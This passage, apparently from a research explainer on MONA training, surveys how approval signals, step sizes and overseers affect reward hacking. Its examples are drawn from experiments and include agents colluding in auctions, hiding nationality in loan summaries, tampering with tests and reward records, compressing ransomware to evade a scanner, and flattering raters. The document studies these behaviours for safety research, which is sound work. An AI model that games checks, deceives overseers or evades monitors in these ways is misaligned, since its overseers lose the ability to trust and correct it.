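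Suppose the limits in one auction are 10 and 6. If the agents compete, the price rises to about 6 and the winner earns about 4. If the agent with the lower limit stays out, the other can win for a penny and earn 9.99. Staying out benefits the first agent only if the other returns the favour in a later auction. The researchers therefore expected ordinary reinforcement learning, which counted rewards from the whole series, to produce collusion. MONA treated each auction as one step, so they expected its agents to keep competing.

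The MONA agents kept competing, but the ordinary agents also ended up competing. During training, the ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding, including telling each other their limits, hinting that they wouldn't bid very hard, and opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal whether their limit was high or low. These attempts earned more reward, but none became a stable habit. The researchers suspect the training was at fault, because two agents were learning at once and the episodes were much longer than in the other language-model tasks.

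Since ordinary training didn't produce the collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it. It did show how hard it was to test MONA on longer tasks with the models of the time. Lindner told Filan that the team had begun with much more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but the agents didn't explore sensible strategies well enough to learn from them. He expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025. He also said that nobody would build a coding agent the way the team did, and that he most wanted to see a realistic test next.

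### Whether to use MONA now

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on current systems, but to monitor for reward hacking and correct the reward when hacking appeared. They reasoned that agents were still weak, that people used them for relatively low-stakes work, and that developers could probably catch and fix hacks before they did catastrophic harm. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it is harder to call the most capable agents weak. But it doesn't follow that MONA would have prevented the attack, and the evidence for the method still comes from small experiments.

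They make an exception when a developer can't accept even a few hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

In their example, a company trains an agent to make money, and the agent starts sending out ransomware, which a basic scanner for malicious code catches. If the company then penalizes the agent for the scanner's reports in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the action look any more useful to the overseer. That is true if the agent compresses the code in one step and the scanner's penalty comes in a later one. But if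 the agent compresses and sends the code in a single step, and the reward for that step includes the scanner's report, MONA would also reinforce evading the scanner, because it would be a single-step hack.

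## Building the approval signal

With k = 1, an agent learns to prepare for later steps only if the overseer's ratings reward it for doing so. How the designer produces those ratings therefore affects how much the agent can learn and whether multi-step hacks come back.

### Judging a plan before it takes effect

Suppose an agent is considering a plan to mislead its overseer about the quality of its work. If it scores the plan by predicting how the overseer will rate it afterwards, the score is high, because by then the overseer will believe the false account. This gives the agent a reason to go ahead. The agent could instead score the plan by the overseer's current judgement. The overseer can see now that the plan is to mislead them, so the plan scores badly.

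The same choice comes up with an agent that can edit the program that scores it. If the agent looks for the plan that will make the program output the highest number, its best plan is to edit the program. If it instead scores each plan with the program as it currently stands, the edit scores poorly because it does none of the work the program rewards. Here, as in the earlier case, the protection comes from using a judge that the plan could not have changed.

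A person can't rate every plan a capable agent considers, because the agent may weigh up several a second for years, in a form that nobody can read. A learned model of the overseer has to stand in for the person, and the agent may then settle on plans that the model rates highly but the person wouldn't. Relying on approval also limits what the agent can achieve, because neither the person nor the model can rate an idea they don't understand. If an agent proposes a chemistry experiment based on a theory it has just worked out, the overseer can't tell in advance whether the experiment is worth doing. The overseer could tell after seeing the results, so a designer may be tempted to let results influence the rating.

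### Foresight in ordinary human feedback

People who train agents by hand already consider an action's later effects when they rate it. In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches an agent and gives feedback on each action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) treat this feedback as a judgment of everything the action is likely to lead to. They conclude that the agent should take the action with the highest expected approval, which means training with a discount factor of zero.

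MacGlashan and colleagues made the idea more precise in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Their method, COACH, treats a trainer's feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy π:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then acts as usual, and V is the expected return if it acts as usual from the start. Suppose a robot learning to fetch a ball earns 4 points on average from its present position, and turning left would raise that to 6. The trainer gives the turn +2. Once the robot always turns left, its average is 6 and the same turn gets 0. Trainers behave roughly like this, praising an action when it improves on what the agent has been doing lately.

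Q already includes the later rewards, so a one-step horizon is enough. A proof in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that adding up exact feedback over later steps makes no difference on average, because the advantages of an agent's own later actions average zero. It would only make the training signal noisier.

Uesato and colleagues suspected that people would find it unnatural to give ratings that keep changing with the agent's policy, but COACH is based on the observation that trainers already do this. Farquhar and colleagues see this research as complementary to MONA, but note that it wasn't about reward hacking. A trainer watching an agent live reacts a moment after each action, when the action's first effects may already be visible, so the feedback isn't purely a forecast.

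### Six ways to produce a rating

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The further down the list a method is, the more its rating depends on what the agent achieves. They expect this to raise measured reward and lower safety.

The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. In the coding task, a programmer would approve of thorough tests because they would catch mistakes in her own code. The agent learns only steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out, so it gets no approval for preparing a hack she wouldn't commit or for taking a good first step in a plan that is beyond her. It can also get approval for a step that only she could follow up, like the driver in Ross and Bagnell's example who is sent down a road that only the demonstrator can drive.

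A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues from there, without seeing what it does next. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing and executing one, so the agent can learn strategies that the overseer couldn't have managed alone. A reward hack can return only if its first step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of overseer to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main coding and loan experiments. COACH similarly assumes that human trainers take the agent's future behaviour into account when they judge an action.

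The overseer can also delegate the forecast to a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. The agent can then learn strategies that only specialists understand, but the overseer has to worry about the specialists' goals. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would approve of the summary because of its high price, without knowing why the price was high. The hack would return even though nobody had waited for the outcome. Traders would have a reason to mark the summary down if the market paid out on its true value, but the designer usually can't measure that.

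In the methods further down the list, the overseer finishes the task, in a realistic simulator or in the real environment, and the reward they earn becomes the approval. The agent can then learn steps whose value the overseer discovers only by building on them. These methods still block hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not those they might complete without realising. Suppose an honest programmer writes code that passes all ten tests when the tests are easy, but only nine of ten when they are thorough. The easy tests would be rated 1.0 and the thorough ones 0.9, so the agent would learn to write easy tests. When the agent then had to write the code itself, it could pass them with a short program that always returned zero, so the trick would work again with k = 1, even though the programmer never cheated.

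If the agent finishes the task in the simulator instead, the approval reflects any hacks that succeed there. With a perfect simulator, the agent has much the same incentives as in outcome training and learns much the same hacks. The only protection is that the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues remark that a designer might as well use ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

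In the last case on the list, the overseer lets the episode run in the real environment, looks at the final reward and gives each step the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The agent can then learn anything outcome training would teach it, including every multi-step hack, so MONA has no benefit over outcome training.

Farquhar and colleagues base the ranking mostly on argument and leave it to others to test it in a realistic setting. The ranking also gives little guidance on who or what the overseer should be. For this role, they suggest a hand-written function, a reward model trained on human preferences, or a language model that checks each step against a set of principles. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it, which gives the overseer more information but makes single-step hacks more likely.

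Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people should see a simulation of what a chatbot's answer leads to before they rate it, because flattering advice looks worse once the rater has seen someone follow it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this deals with a single-step hack but invites multi-step ones. They would rather keep outcomes out of the rating and use other methods against flattery. Their advice is better suited to agents that have many steps to prepare a deception than to a chatbot that gives one answer at a time.

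### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested one outcome-based rating, in the loan task. Normally a language model rated the agent's summary of the application. In this experiment, a frozen model, one that training doesn't change, read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary, and the horizon was still one step.

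With this arrangement, the agent gains nothing by cooperating with its own later self, but it can still gain by influencing the frozen model, and it quickly learned to do so. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Changing only the applicant's nationality affected the loan decisions, as it had with ordinary reinforcement learning.

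An example from the loan task shows how little the agent needs to do. The applicant is a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and has expenses of $61,113. When the application describes her as Welsh, the agent's summary says she has a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it describes her as English, the summary gives the same figures but adds that they leave her very little disposable income. Neither summary mentions nationality. A model needs no special training to treat the second summary as a reason to refuse the loan, so freezing the model that reads the summaries offers little protection.

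### Step labels taken from final answers

Many developers already rate steps by their outcomes, especially in mathematics. They train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and need a large number of labelled steps to train it on. Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced labels automatically by having a second language model, the completer, continue the solution from each step several times. The label depends on how many of the N continuations reach the known answer a*:

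$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach } a^*}{N} \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one does} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they marked by hand. With a large completer and N = 4, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell as N grew further, probably because the completer sometimes recovers from a bad step. If it recovers in 5% of continuations, a bad step gets a hard label of 1 in 19% of cases with N = 4 and 34% with N = 8.

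The labels were good enough to train a useful reward model, which scored each step of a solution. Training with it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 81.8% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions. On harder problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step scores and to 31.3% with whole-solution scores.

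As a source of approval for MONA, though, these labels have the same flaw as the frozen loan officer, since another model finishes the task and the result determines the rating. Farquhar and colleagues list this method among those a designer shouldn't use. It does little harm on mathematics problems with a fixed answer, because the agent can't alter the answer. The worst likely result is credit for faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But if an early step in a programming task can alter the test file, the model that finishes the task would pass the altered tests more often, and the labels would favour the step that altered them.

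*DuaShepherd* (2025) separates a step's correctness, which a person can judge by reading it, from its potential, the chance that it leads to the right answer. The method trains one reward model on human labels for correctness and another on *Math-Shepherd* labels for potential, then uses both to train a single model that predicts the two scores. The correctness score is safer for approval training, but a potential score would also be acceptable if someone predicted it from reading the step, without sampling what comes next.

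Some methods tie the step score even more closely to results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the agent's own attempts. If the agent discovered a hack in one round, the steps that led to it could then get higher ratings in the next, which is close to recreating ordinary reinforcement learning. The survey also reports that automatic step labels can be less reliable than labels from people or language model judges. So keeping outcomes out of the ratings doesn't necessarily make them less accurate.

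### Rating one action and carrying out another

Even if the overseer's rating is well founded, the training process can receive a different one. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to control its approval for the current step, so corrupting the record of that approval could still increase its reward.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to propose an action, wait for a person to rate it, and only then act. An action that would corrupt the record then gets an honest rating before it can do any damage. But the agent has to wait for a rating at every step. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to give much the same protection without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the overseer rates the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

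Suppose the agent either does honest work, which the overseer rates 1, or tampers, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the system records next. The agent currently chooses each half the time, so with separate draws, half of all ratings get the extra 10 points whichever action they concern:

| | Recorded rating if the overseer rates the action taken | Average recorded rating with separate draws |
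|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

When the overseer rates the action taken, tampering scores 9 points higher than honest work. When the overseer instead rates a separately drawn action, honest work scores 1 point higher, the same margin as if tampering had no effect. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with separate draws, tampering that shifts all ratings by the same amount does not change the margin on average.

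They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The system stored each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push the blocks. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was better than most designers could expect. These are their results for the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods, along with three comparisons:

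| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, one-step horizon | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, one-step horizon | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The fall from 78% to 18% doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the ordinary agent learned from rewards and the approval agent from approval. But the approval agent's behavior fits the theory. It tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but didn't go out of its way to reach the blocks. Decoupling alone accounts for the further fall to 6%, which matches the rate for the agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the results are averages of only two runs.

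The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did better with an overseer that didn't try to detect tampering.

The proof doesn't cover an action that raises only its own rating, such as a misleading proposal that affects the person who reads it but doesn't change the ratings of other actions. Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to imagine the effects of actions that the agent never takes. And it protects the rating only from tampering on its way from the overseer to the training process, so a rating based on a rollout can still favour a hack.

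### Noisy and learned approval

An overseer who never looks at outcomes will still make mistakes. In MONA's gridworld, where the agent can block a camera to get rewarded twice, random errors in the forecast made the agent need a longer horizon to do the task well. This is partly because the ratings of right and wrong moves can be close. In the four-move example from the previous section, the right first move scored 0.96 and a move towards the camera 0.93. If each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the wrong move will score higher about a third of the time. A longer horizon includes the reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole, which is too large for errors of that size to hide. But it also comes closer to including the extra reward for blocking the camera.

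Unlike random errors, a learned overseer's mistakes tend to recur on the same kind of case, so an agent can learn to exploit them. The agent can also improve until the overseer can no longer judge it reliably. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model with a majority vote for choosing among 256 answers to a hard mathematics problem. Before reinforcement learning, the reward model chose correctly 37.3% of the time and the vote 35.1%. After training had improved the language model, the reward model chose correctly 41.1% of the time and the vote 42.3%. The researchers concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

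Heath tried learned approval in MONA's gridworld in March 2026. He collected examples of moves and trained two simple classifiers on them. One estimated the probability that the agent was doing the task as intended, and the other the probability that it was cheating. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second. In some runs he also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match how often the predicted behaviour occurs.

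Heath's best agent used calibrated approval and a one-step horizon. It never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath thinks the agent had learned too little, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it any coherent behavior, good or bad.

The amount of training supports that reading, since the best run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments. If each training step is one move, that is about 31 full-length episodes. Most settings had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences between them. The paper has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and language-model agents did part of the coding and experiments. Its main comparison, between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, reuses data from the original experiments.

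The classifiers were also trained with labelled examples of cheating, which a real overseer might lack. Labelling these examples is easy in a gridworld with a single known trick. But a designer who could label every hack in a real task could penalise the hacks directly and would have less need for MONA. A harder and more useful test would be to train the overseer only on examples of good work, then run the agent long enough to find the gaps in the overseer's judgement.

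### A check on any rating

A designer can check any proposed source of approval by asking whether the overseer could have given the rating before anyone carried out the action. A trial run in a simulator counts as carrying it out, because the outcome can then affect the rating just as it can after a real run. A programmer's opinion of a set of tests passes this check, but a rating given only after the code is written fails it, as does the frozen model's loan decision.

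The designer should ask the same question about the labels used to train a learned overseer. The *Math-Shepherd* reward model can score a step before anyone writes the next one, but it learned to do so from finished solutions, so it may favour whatever made those solutions succeed.

A rating can pass the check and still be unsafe. A prediction market can set its price before the agent acts but still reward a hack traders have spotted. The overseer may also be wrong about what the action will do.

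When the overseer can't keep up with the agent, the designer can save what was known at each decision and show the overseer only that. This record has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, or a later action could change the evidence for an earlier one. For the few actions that could damage the records or mislead the overseer, it is safer to get the rating before the agent acts.

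## Choosing the size of a step

A one-step horizon does nothing to prevent a hack that fits inside one step, so the method's safety depends on where each step ends.

### Two limits on the size

Because a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response, one step for an agent that uses a computer is usually one tool call, such as a command or a web request. A designer can also group calls into a block and give the block a single rating. The agent still reads the result of each call, but training credits every call with the whole block's rating. Suppose the third call in a block weakens a test and the eighteenth runs it. The passing test may raise the block's rating, and training would then reinforce both calls. If each call had its own rating, the third would get no credit for the pass.

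Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. The step should also be safely smaller than the smallest unit in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. David Lindner told Filan that such harm includes setting up a plan from which people couldn't recover.

The stricter limit has to set the length of a block, which can mean many more judgements. Suppose a reviewer can reliably judge 50 calls of programming work at a time, but the agent has the password to a live database and could destroy the customer records in five calls. The blocks then have to be shorter than five calls. With blocks of four, a task of 400 calls needs 100 judgements instead of eight.

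Making steps smaller doesn't help if a single command can destroy a database. A bad rating makes the agent less likely to run the command again but doesn't bring the data back. The designer has to take away the password, give the agent a copy of the database or require permission before the command runs. Steps can also be too small to judge, because a single mouse click may look the same in an honest plan and a dishonest one. If every step small enough to be safe is too small for the overseer to judge, then during training the agent shouldn't have the permissions that make larger steps dangerous.

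A short action can also have long effects. Filan raised the case of an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer may see that the optimiser pursues the right target without being able to foresee how. Lindner replied that approving the action on those grounds makes the rating depend on the outcome again, and said he had no general answer. So the harm limit has to cover all the effects of a step, however quickly the agent takes it.

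To find the limits, Lindner suggests working out how much harm a model could do in a given time and testing how well the overseer judges work of different lengths. For example, a designer could plant known faults in blocks of 5, 20 and 50 calls and see how many the overseer finds.

### Hacks that fit inside one step

Agents in MONA's coding task sometimes hard-coded the expected test outputs. Newer agents have found less obvious shortcuts. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build a software library. When the agents could use the tests as they worked, they put what the tests checked into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. An overseer who read only the test results would approve this work.

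*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) found that agents exploited a visible score in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. Twelve of the 13 agents did so at least once, and more capable agents tended to do it more often. These figures cover runs of up to 30 rounds, so they don't show how many of the exploits would fit in one step.

A chatbot's reply is also a single step, and approval training can teach the chatbot to flatter whoever rates it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which used Anthropic's data on which replies people preferred. The study found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of preference, and that people sometimes chose a well-written flattering reply over a correct one. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback can also produce answers that are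 convincing but wrong.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured a large effect of this kind. In their simulated shop, a customer sees only the prices and asks the assistant about a feature. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for the customer's immediate satisfaction. These are the shares of replies that said the cheapest product had the feature:

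| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's own probability estimates suggested that it had stopped reporting the facts more than it had become confused about them. Immediate satisfaction is a form of approval, because the customer gives it before learning what the product is like. Keeping outcomes out of the rating protects against multi-step hacks, but it helps this hack succeed.

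People don't necessarily reward ever more flattery, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the version with no special instructions. Training on such ratings would push a model away from blunt accuracy, but perhaps not all the way to constant agreement.

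Flattery also has sources other than approval training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

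These results are compatible with Liang and colleagues' much larger effect. Yang and colleagues' models learned from general collections of preferred and rejected replies, whereas the shop assistant was trained on satisfaction where the truth often disappoints. If a designer switches from approval to imitation to avoid flattery, the model may still learn to flatter from the demonstrations.

### A long chain of reasoning is one step

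A reasoning model can reason for thousands of words before it answers or calls a tool. It receives nothing from the environment during that time, so the reasoning and the answer or tool call that follows count as one step. Training with a horizon of one step can therefore still reward long plans made in the reasoning, including plans to mislead the overseer.

An overseer who sees only the answer can't tell how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined models that got science questions right by guessing an answer and checking that it fitted. The paper conjectures that rewarding only final answers encourages this.

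The overseer could also read the model's reasoning, but Lindner warned Filan that rewarding reasoning for looking good may only teach the model to hide the bad parts. That would resemble the loan task, where the agents communicated an applicant's nationality without mentioning it.

Another option is to cut the reasoning into pieces and treat each as a step, so that an early piece gets no credit for what a later one achieves. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about MONA described how this might work. A person would see the problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next pieces, and choose between the two. They should prefer several small steps that they understand to one large step that they don't, even if the large step is correct. Because nobody could follow a very long chain of reasoning without help, AI debaters would argue for each piece, for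 instance by pointing out that one only rephrases something written 50,000 tokens earlier.

The model shouldn't decide where its steps end. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps, a model learned to pad its solutions with easy steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. Under a different reward, solutions shrank to a single step. Shrinking would be more dangerous for approval training, because merging steps turns a multi-step hack into a single-step one. Fixed boundaries, say every 500 tokens, prevent this but will sometimes split a thought in half.

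### What the judgements cost

Consider an invented agent that makes 400 tool calls on a task lasting an eight-hour day. The designer can rate every call, every block of 20 or the whole day's work:

| Calls per step | Judgements per attempt | What the overseer has to do | What the agent can still get away with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Forecast the use of one command, often without knowing the plan behind it | A harmful command that looks useful, or a misleading explanation |
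| 20 | 20 | Follow about 24 minutes of work and forecast where it leads | Tampering with a check and benefiting from it within the same block |
| 400 | 1 | Judge a whole day's work and everything it may lead to | Any hack that fits into a day and fools the overseer at the end |

In the last row the whole episode is one step, so a one-step horizon no longer restricts anything.

With eight attempts at each of 1,000 training tasks, the three choices need 3.2 million, 160,000 and 8,000 judgements. If a person took ten minutes over each block of 20 calls, the 160,000 judgements would take nearly 27,000 hours. People could therefore rate only a sample, and a model trained on their ratings would have to rate the rest.

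Judging more often also takes more compute when the overseer is a model, because it has to know what happened earlier in the task. If it rereads the record from the start before each of n judgements, it reads the equivalent of (n + 1)/2 full records. At 500 tokens per call, the full record is 200,000 tokens long. The overseer would read about 40 million tokens per attempt if it judged every call, compared with 2.1 million if it judged blocks of 20 calls. Summaries would reduce the reading, but if the agent writes them, it has another way to mislead the overseer.

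Filan suggested that MONA might save computing power, since training doesn't pass rewards back through long episodes. Lindner agreed but pointed out that producing the approval also takes a lot of resources. Approval is needed only during training, though, whereas a monitor has to run for as long as the agent is in use.

Simple automatic checks can cover individual calls while the overseer judges larger blocks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a language model to help judge whether an agent follows a good working process, such as repeatedly fixing code and retesting it. An agent could satisfy that judge by running the same test command several times, so the designers added rules that penalise repeated or useless commands. Each call that breaks a rule loses a point. The rules never add points, so the agent can't earn reward by making calls just to satisfy them.

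### Blocks of a hundred actions

A reader of the MONA blog post asked how the method would train a general computer-using agent. The reader imagined a trillion small actions, with models debating each one for 10,000 tokens, and worried that the agent would learn to please the judges without getting anything done.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, thought a fairly weak agent wouldn't need the debate and a person or a language model could rate it directly. If the overseer mistakenly approved of clicking "Menu" while the agent was booking a restaurant table, they could approve of going back at the next step. The agent might be inefficient but would still be useful. If each action was as small as a click, he recommended steps of perhaps 100 actions. The overseer would then judge the invented agent four times instead of 400, but the agent would have about two hours of work within each step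 to prepare and carry out a hack.

Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This is looser than allowing only ratings that someone could have given before the action. It is consistent with MONA's theorem, in which the agent already has an incentive to control the state its action produces, and it would prevent many careless ratings. But if a step contains 100 actions, its immediate result could include a successful hack, so showing the overseer the result is safest when steps are small.

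The reader also asked why companies weren't already training agents this way if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about his employer, but said he didn't think any leading laboratory was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements. He also expected MONA to lower the measured reward in many cases, and in early 2025, when he was writing, he saw too little serious reward hacking to justify that loss. Researchers have since found agents cheating on long programming tasks, which weakens this last reason, but the cost of the judgements is still an obstacle.

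### Why the overseer needs help

Shorter steps give the agent less room to deceive the overseer, but it can flatter the overseer even in a very short step. The overseer also has to get better at judging each step, perhaps with help from research assistants or a model that looks for flaws.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such a critic at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, the judge, read the written solution but not the hidden reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was right. When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

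They then had the same model also play a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the known answers. The stability matters more than the small gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

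Critics can also exploit a judge. Before the researchers set a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for a careful explanation. The judge also had to decide only whether an answer was correct, which is easier than forecasting where 20 tool calls will lead.

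Training still needs a short horizon even when the overseer has this kind of help. In MONA's coding task, a later reward could outweigh the rating of the tests, and Farquhar and colleagues expect every existing form of help to stop working at some level of capability. Help also doesn't change how much harm the agent can do in one step. With good assistants, an overseer might judge 100 calls at a time instead of 20, but if the agent can do serious damage in 30 calls, each step still has to be well below 30.

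## Estimating the capability that is given up

An agent with a short horizon can't learn as much from its own results, so it usually ends up less capable. The size of the loss depends on the task and is easy to measure badly.

### Comparing agents on true value

An agent trained on the whole episode should earn more measured reward than one trained with k = 1, because its training maximises that reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as true almost by definition. In their coding task, though, the agents with higher measured reward did worse on the held-out tests. A designer who looked only at measured reward would have wrongly concluded that training with k = 1 made the agents worse.

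To estimate the real loss, the designer needs a measure of true value that neither agent trained on, such as hidden tests or an expert's review of a sample of finished work. It also helps to separate tasks with a sound reward from tasks with a faulty one, since a short horizon can hurt on one group and help on the other. Here are invented results for two agents on 1,000 programming tasks:

| | Full horizon | One step |
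|---|---|---|
| Sound check (800 tasks): passes, all genuine | 560 | 496 |
| Faulty check (200 tasks): all passes | 190 | 110 |
| Faulty check (200 tasks): genuine passes | 60 | 100 |

The full-horizon agent passes 750 tasks and the one-step agent 606, but only 620 and 596 of those passes are genuine, so the true loss is 24 tasks rather than 144. Compared with the full-horizon agent, the one-step agent solved 64 fewer tasks where the check was sound and 40 more where it was faulty. At the same success rates, it would solve more tasks overall if more than about 29% of them had faulty checks. A share that high is plausible, since Rajan's audit found that the tests for 22.4% of the programming tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one.

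*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between true and measured reward the proxy gap. In the example, this gap is 130 tasks for the full-horizon agent and 10 for the other agent. The count still treats a false pass as an ordinary failure, although a false pass can do more harm because someone may rely on the work.

Both agents should start from the same model and get the same feedback, including the overseer's ratings. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of the horizon and of extra information. The designer should compare the agents after the same number of attempts and again after the same total spending. If rating an attempt costs as much as running it, an agent trained without ratings gets twice as many attempts for the same money. Measuring at several points in training also helps distinguish an agent that learns slowly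 from one that has stopped improving.

### Go, where the reward is sound

The rules of Go settle who has won, so any playing strength that an agent loses to a short horizon is a real loss.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then played against themselves and learned from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation and started with only the rules. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

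That score doesn't measure only the capability lost through imitation, because the original AlphaGo had also learned from self-play and the two programs had different designs. Scientific American reports that the older program used several neural networks and 48 specialised chips, while AlphaGo Zero used one network and four chips. DeepMind's researchers made a cleaner comparison by training a second network, with AlphaGo Zero's architecture, to predict human players' moves. This second network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

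This comparison between imitation and outcome training estimates the capability given up at k = 0. Nobody appears to have trained a Go program on one-step human approval, but such a program would probably have missed AlphaGo's move 37. A game of Go brings no reward until it ends, so with k = 1 only the overseer's approval would train each move. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because its purpose surprised even top players.

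Suppose an expert gives the agent a 50% chance of winning after the usual move, but 42% after a surprising move, because she expects an ordinary continuation. The agent has a strong follow-up she hasn't thought of, which would raise its chances to 60%. If she rates each move by how much it changes her forecast, the surprising move gets −8 and the follow-up gets +18. With k = 1, training makes the surprising move less likely, so the agent rarely reaches the position where the follow-up is useful. With the full horizon, training makes the surprising move more likely, because the agent wins 60% of the games in which it plays that move, instead of 50%.

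The expert could consult a strong Go program before rating each move. She would then probably approve of the surprising move, but the program's foresight would come from training on the results of finished games. That is harmless in Go, where nobody can tamper with the rules. In a task with a faulty score, a program trained this way might also have learned to rate hacks highly.

With one-step approval, the agent could still learn moves that the expert recognises as good but wouldn't have found. It would miss only the good moves that still look wrong to her after she has studied them.

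### Step ratings in mathematics

Early comparisons of step feedback with outcome feedback used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can read each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school problems and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer rested on at least one wrong step.

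One method had a one-step horizon. The language model wrote 96 candidates for the next step of a solution, and a reward model trained on human judgements of individual steps picked the best. This repeated until the solution was complete, and the language model learned to imitate the chosen steps. In a second method, the language model wrote 96 whole solutions, a reward model trained on final answers scored them, and the language model learned from the highest-scoring one. A third method used only a check of the final answer.

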